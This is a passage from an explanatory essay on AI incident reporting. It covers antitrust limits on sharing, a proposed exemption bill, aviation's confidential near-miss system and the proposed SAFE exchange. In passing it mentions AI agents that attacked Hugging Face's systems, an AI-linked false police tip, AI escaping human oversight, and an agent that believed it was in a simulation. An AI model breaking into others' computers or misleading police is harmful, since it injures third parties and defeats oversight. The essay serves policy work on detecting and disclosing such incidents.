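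Uncertainty can deter companies from lawful exchanges too. Meserole testified that the Forum's members had taken a "fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to detect distillation, and hadn't discussed how to counter it. The government had withdrawn its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2024. *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance* describes the government's consultation on replacing them.

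A company avoids much of this risk if it gives its records to independent researchers or a regulator, because it can decide to do so alone and no competitor receives anything. The risk returns if companies agree on what to withhold, or if the platform passes one company's plans to another.

Rival AI companies need to hear about one another's incidents, and an intermediary can pass on that information. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *The new horizontal guidelines*, EU guidance suggests that an independent third party could manage a pool of data in which each company sees only its own information and the combined results. An incident exchange could similarly send every member a description of the faulty test environment without naming the company or the model.

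A bill from U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would go further. It would exempt companies from antitrust law when they exchange information on serious AI security risks in good faith and for that purpose only. A company would have to prove that it met these conditions, and the exemption wouldn't cover exchanges of price or cost information. The listed risks include AI that escapes human oversight, so the bill would probably cover an exchange about the attack on Hugging Face, but it might not cover one about the false police tip.

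The bill would also let companies agree to delay a model if they notify the Department of Justice first, which is much more controversial than sharing information. In September 2026, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The same month, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety regulation and antitrust exemptions, as Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported.

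Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption for agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. These objections are much weaker against a narrow exchange of incident reports, which might get support more easily in a separate bill.

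### Can voluntary sharing be enough?

Drug companies are a poor example of purely voluntary sharing, because they made their promise under outside pressure. Aviation offers a better one.

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its way to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. *Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Hooey, 2021) presents the crash as part of the background to the American system for reporting near misses, known as ASRS, which Hooey directs at NASA. ASRS has taken voluntary reports from pilots and others since 1976. The aviation regulator, the FAA, pays for most of it and offers people who report a lapse conditional immunity from punishment, according to SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* (2024).

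In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes using NASA's confidential system for reporting aviation safety incidents. An air traffic controller had told him to stay out of a busy area, but another radio call drowned out the part of the message that distinguished "remain clear" from "you are cleared", and he flew in. Nothing happened, but the same confusion could kill people on another day. He reported this to NASA, which had no power to punish him. NASA keeps reporters' identities confidential but makes its database and safety bulletins available to everyone.

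This is strong evidence against the view that only compulsion works. A legal duty to report might have made Accascina more likely to keep quiet, because reporting would have meant confessing to a violation. Companies with an embarrassing AI incident are in a similar position, and a law that punishes them for what they report gives them a reason not to look for problems.

A group of companies is trying to copy the aviation model. In August 2026, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed a confidential exchange called SAFE in the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). The contributors included Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked the month before, and Nvidia. Members would have to report breaches and some near misses, even if the AI agent involved believed it was in a simulation.

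Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) lists the proposed deadlines:

- tell the affected organisations as soon as possible
- send SAFE a confidential report within four business days
- publish a preliminary account within 30 days, when appropriate
- report on repairs within 90 days

Under these rules, the Philadelphia police might have heard from Anthropic sooner after it discovered the false tip, but not before.

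SAFE lacks two features that make the aviation system work. It offers companies no legal protection when they report, and it has no independent operator like NASA. The participating organisations would run it, with governments as "non-controlling observers". Accascina wants public institutions to help define incidents and share the lessons, and he argues that the company involved shouldn't be the only judge of whether publication is safe.

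Copying the immunity would be difficult. It protects a person who made an honest mistake, and the public may be less willing to accept it for a large company whose model broke into someone else's computers. A closer equivalent would protect individual engineers who report a problem at their own company.

Aviation also has mandatory reporting, and voluntary reports add details that the mandatory system may miss, according to SKYbrary's *Voluntary Occurrence Reporting*. Specialists investigate aviation accidents and publish detailed findings, but public AI incident databases have no such investigators, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). *Beyond Training* (2026) draws on the researcher Chatzipanagiotis, who wants the EU to separate AI incident reports from legal liability and set up independent investigators. The paper warns that when investigators aren't independent of both companies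 and regulators, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

Justin Philip Flores, a reader of Accascina's article, raised the most serious objection. Air traffic controllers can see a plane in the wrong place even if the pilot says nothing, but the public often learns of an AI incident only when the company chooses to disclose it. Immunity gives pilots a reason to report because they risk getting caught if they stay silent, a risk AI companies may not face. Accascina conceded that this was a "very good point" and replied that SAFE would at least create a common record where none exists.

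Several proposals for AI are meant to avoid this problem. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* would require organisations to report certain incidents and encourage anyone to report others. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also cites ASRS as a model, but allows for both mandatory and voluntary reporting. The Federation of American Scientists prefers a voluntary federal hub.

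Other proposals would rely less on the companies. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) calls for legal protection for outside researchers who find flaws, and a central body to pass on their reports. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, released a system that sends one report to every organisation that needs it, though only a few had agreed to receive reports at launch. Outsiders can find flaws in products they use, but they can't see a company's private tests.

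Voluntary reporting could work for near misses and for lessons that rivals want from one another. It is much less reliable for serious incidents that only the company can see, and for transcripts that might show its published scores to be wrong. Drug companies shared data as promised but kept control over which trials were eligible, and AI companies would be tempted to do the same with their own data.

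Nvidia's Justin Boitano compared the software that records an AI agent's actions to an aircraft's flight recorder. Regulators require airliners to carry flight recorders, but pilots can choose whether to tell NASA about a near miss. AI law could likewise require companies to keep their transcripts and search them promptly for serious incidents, while leaving reports of minor ones voluntary.
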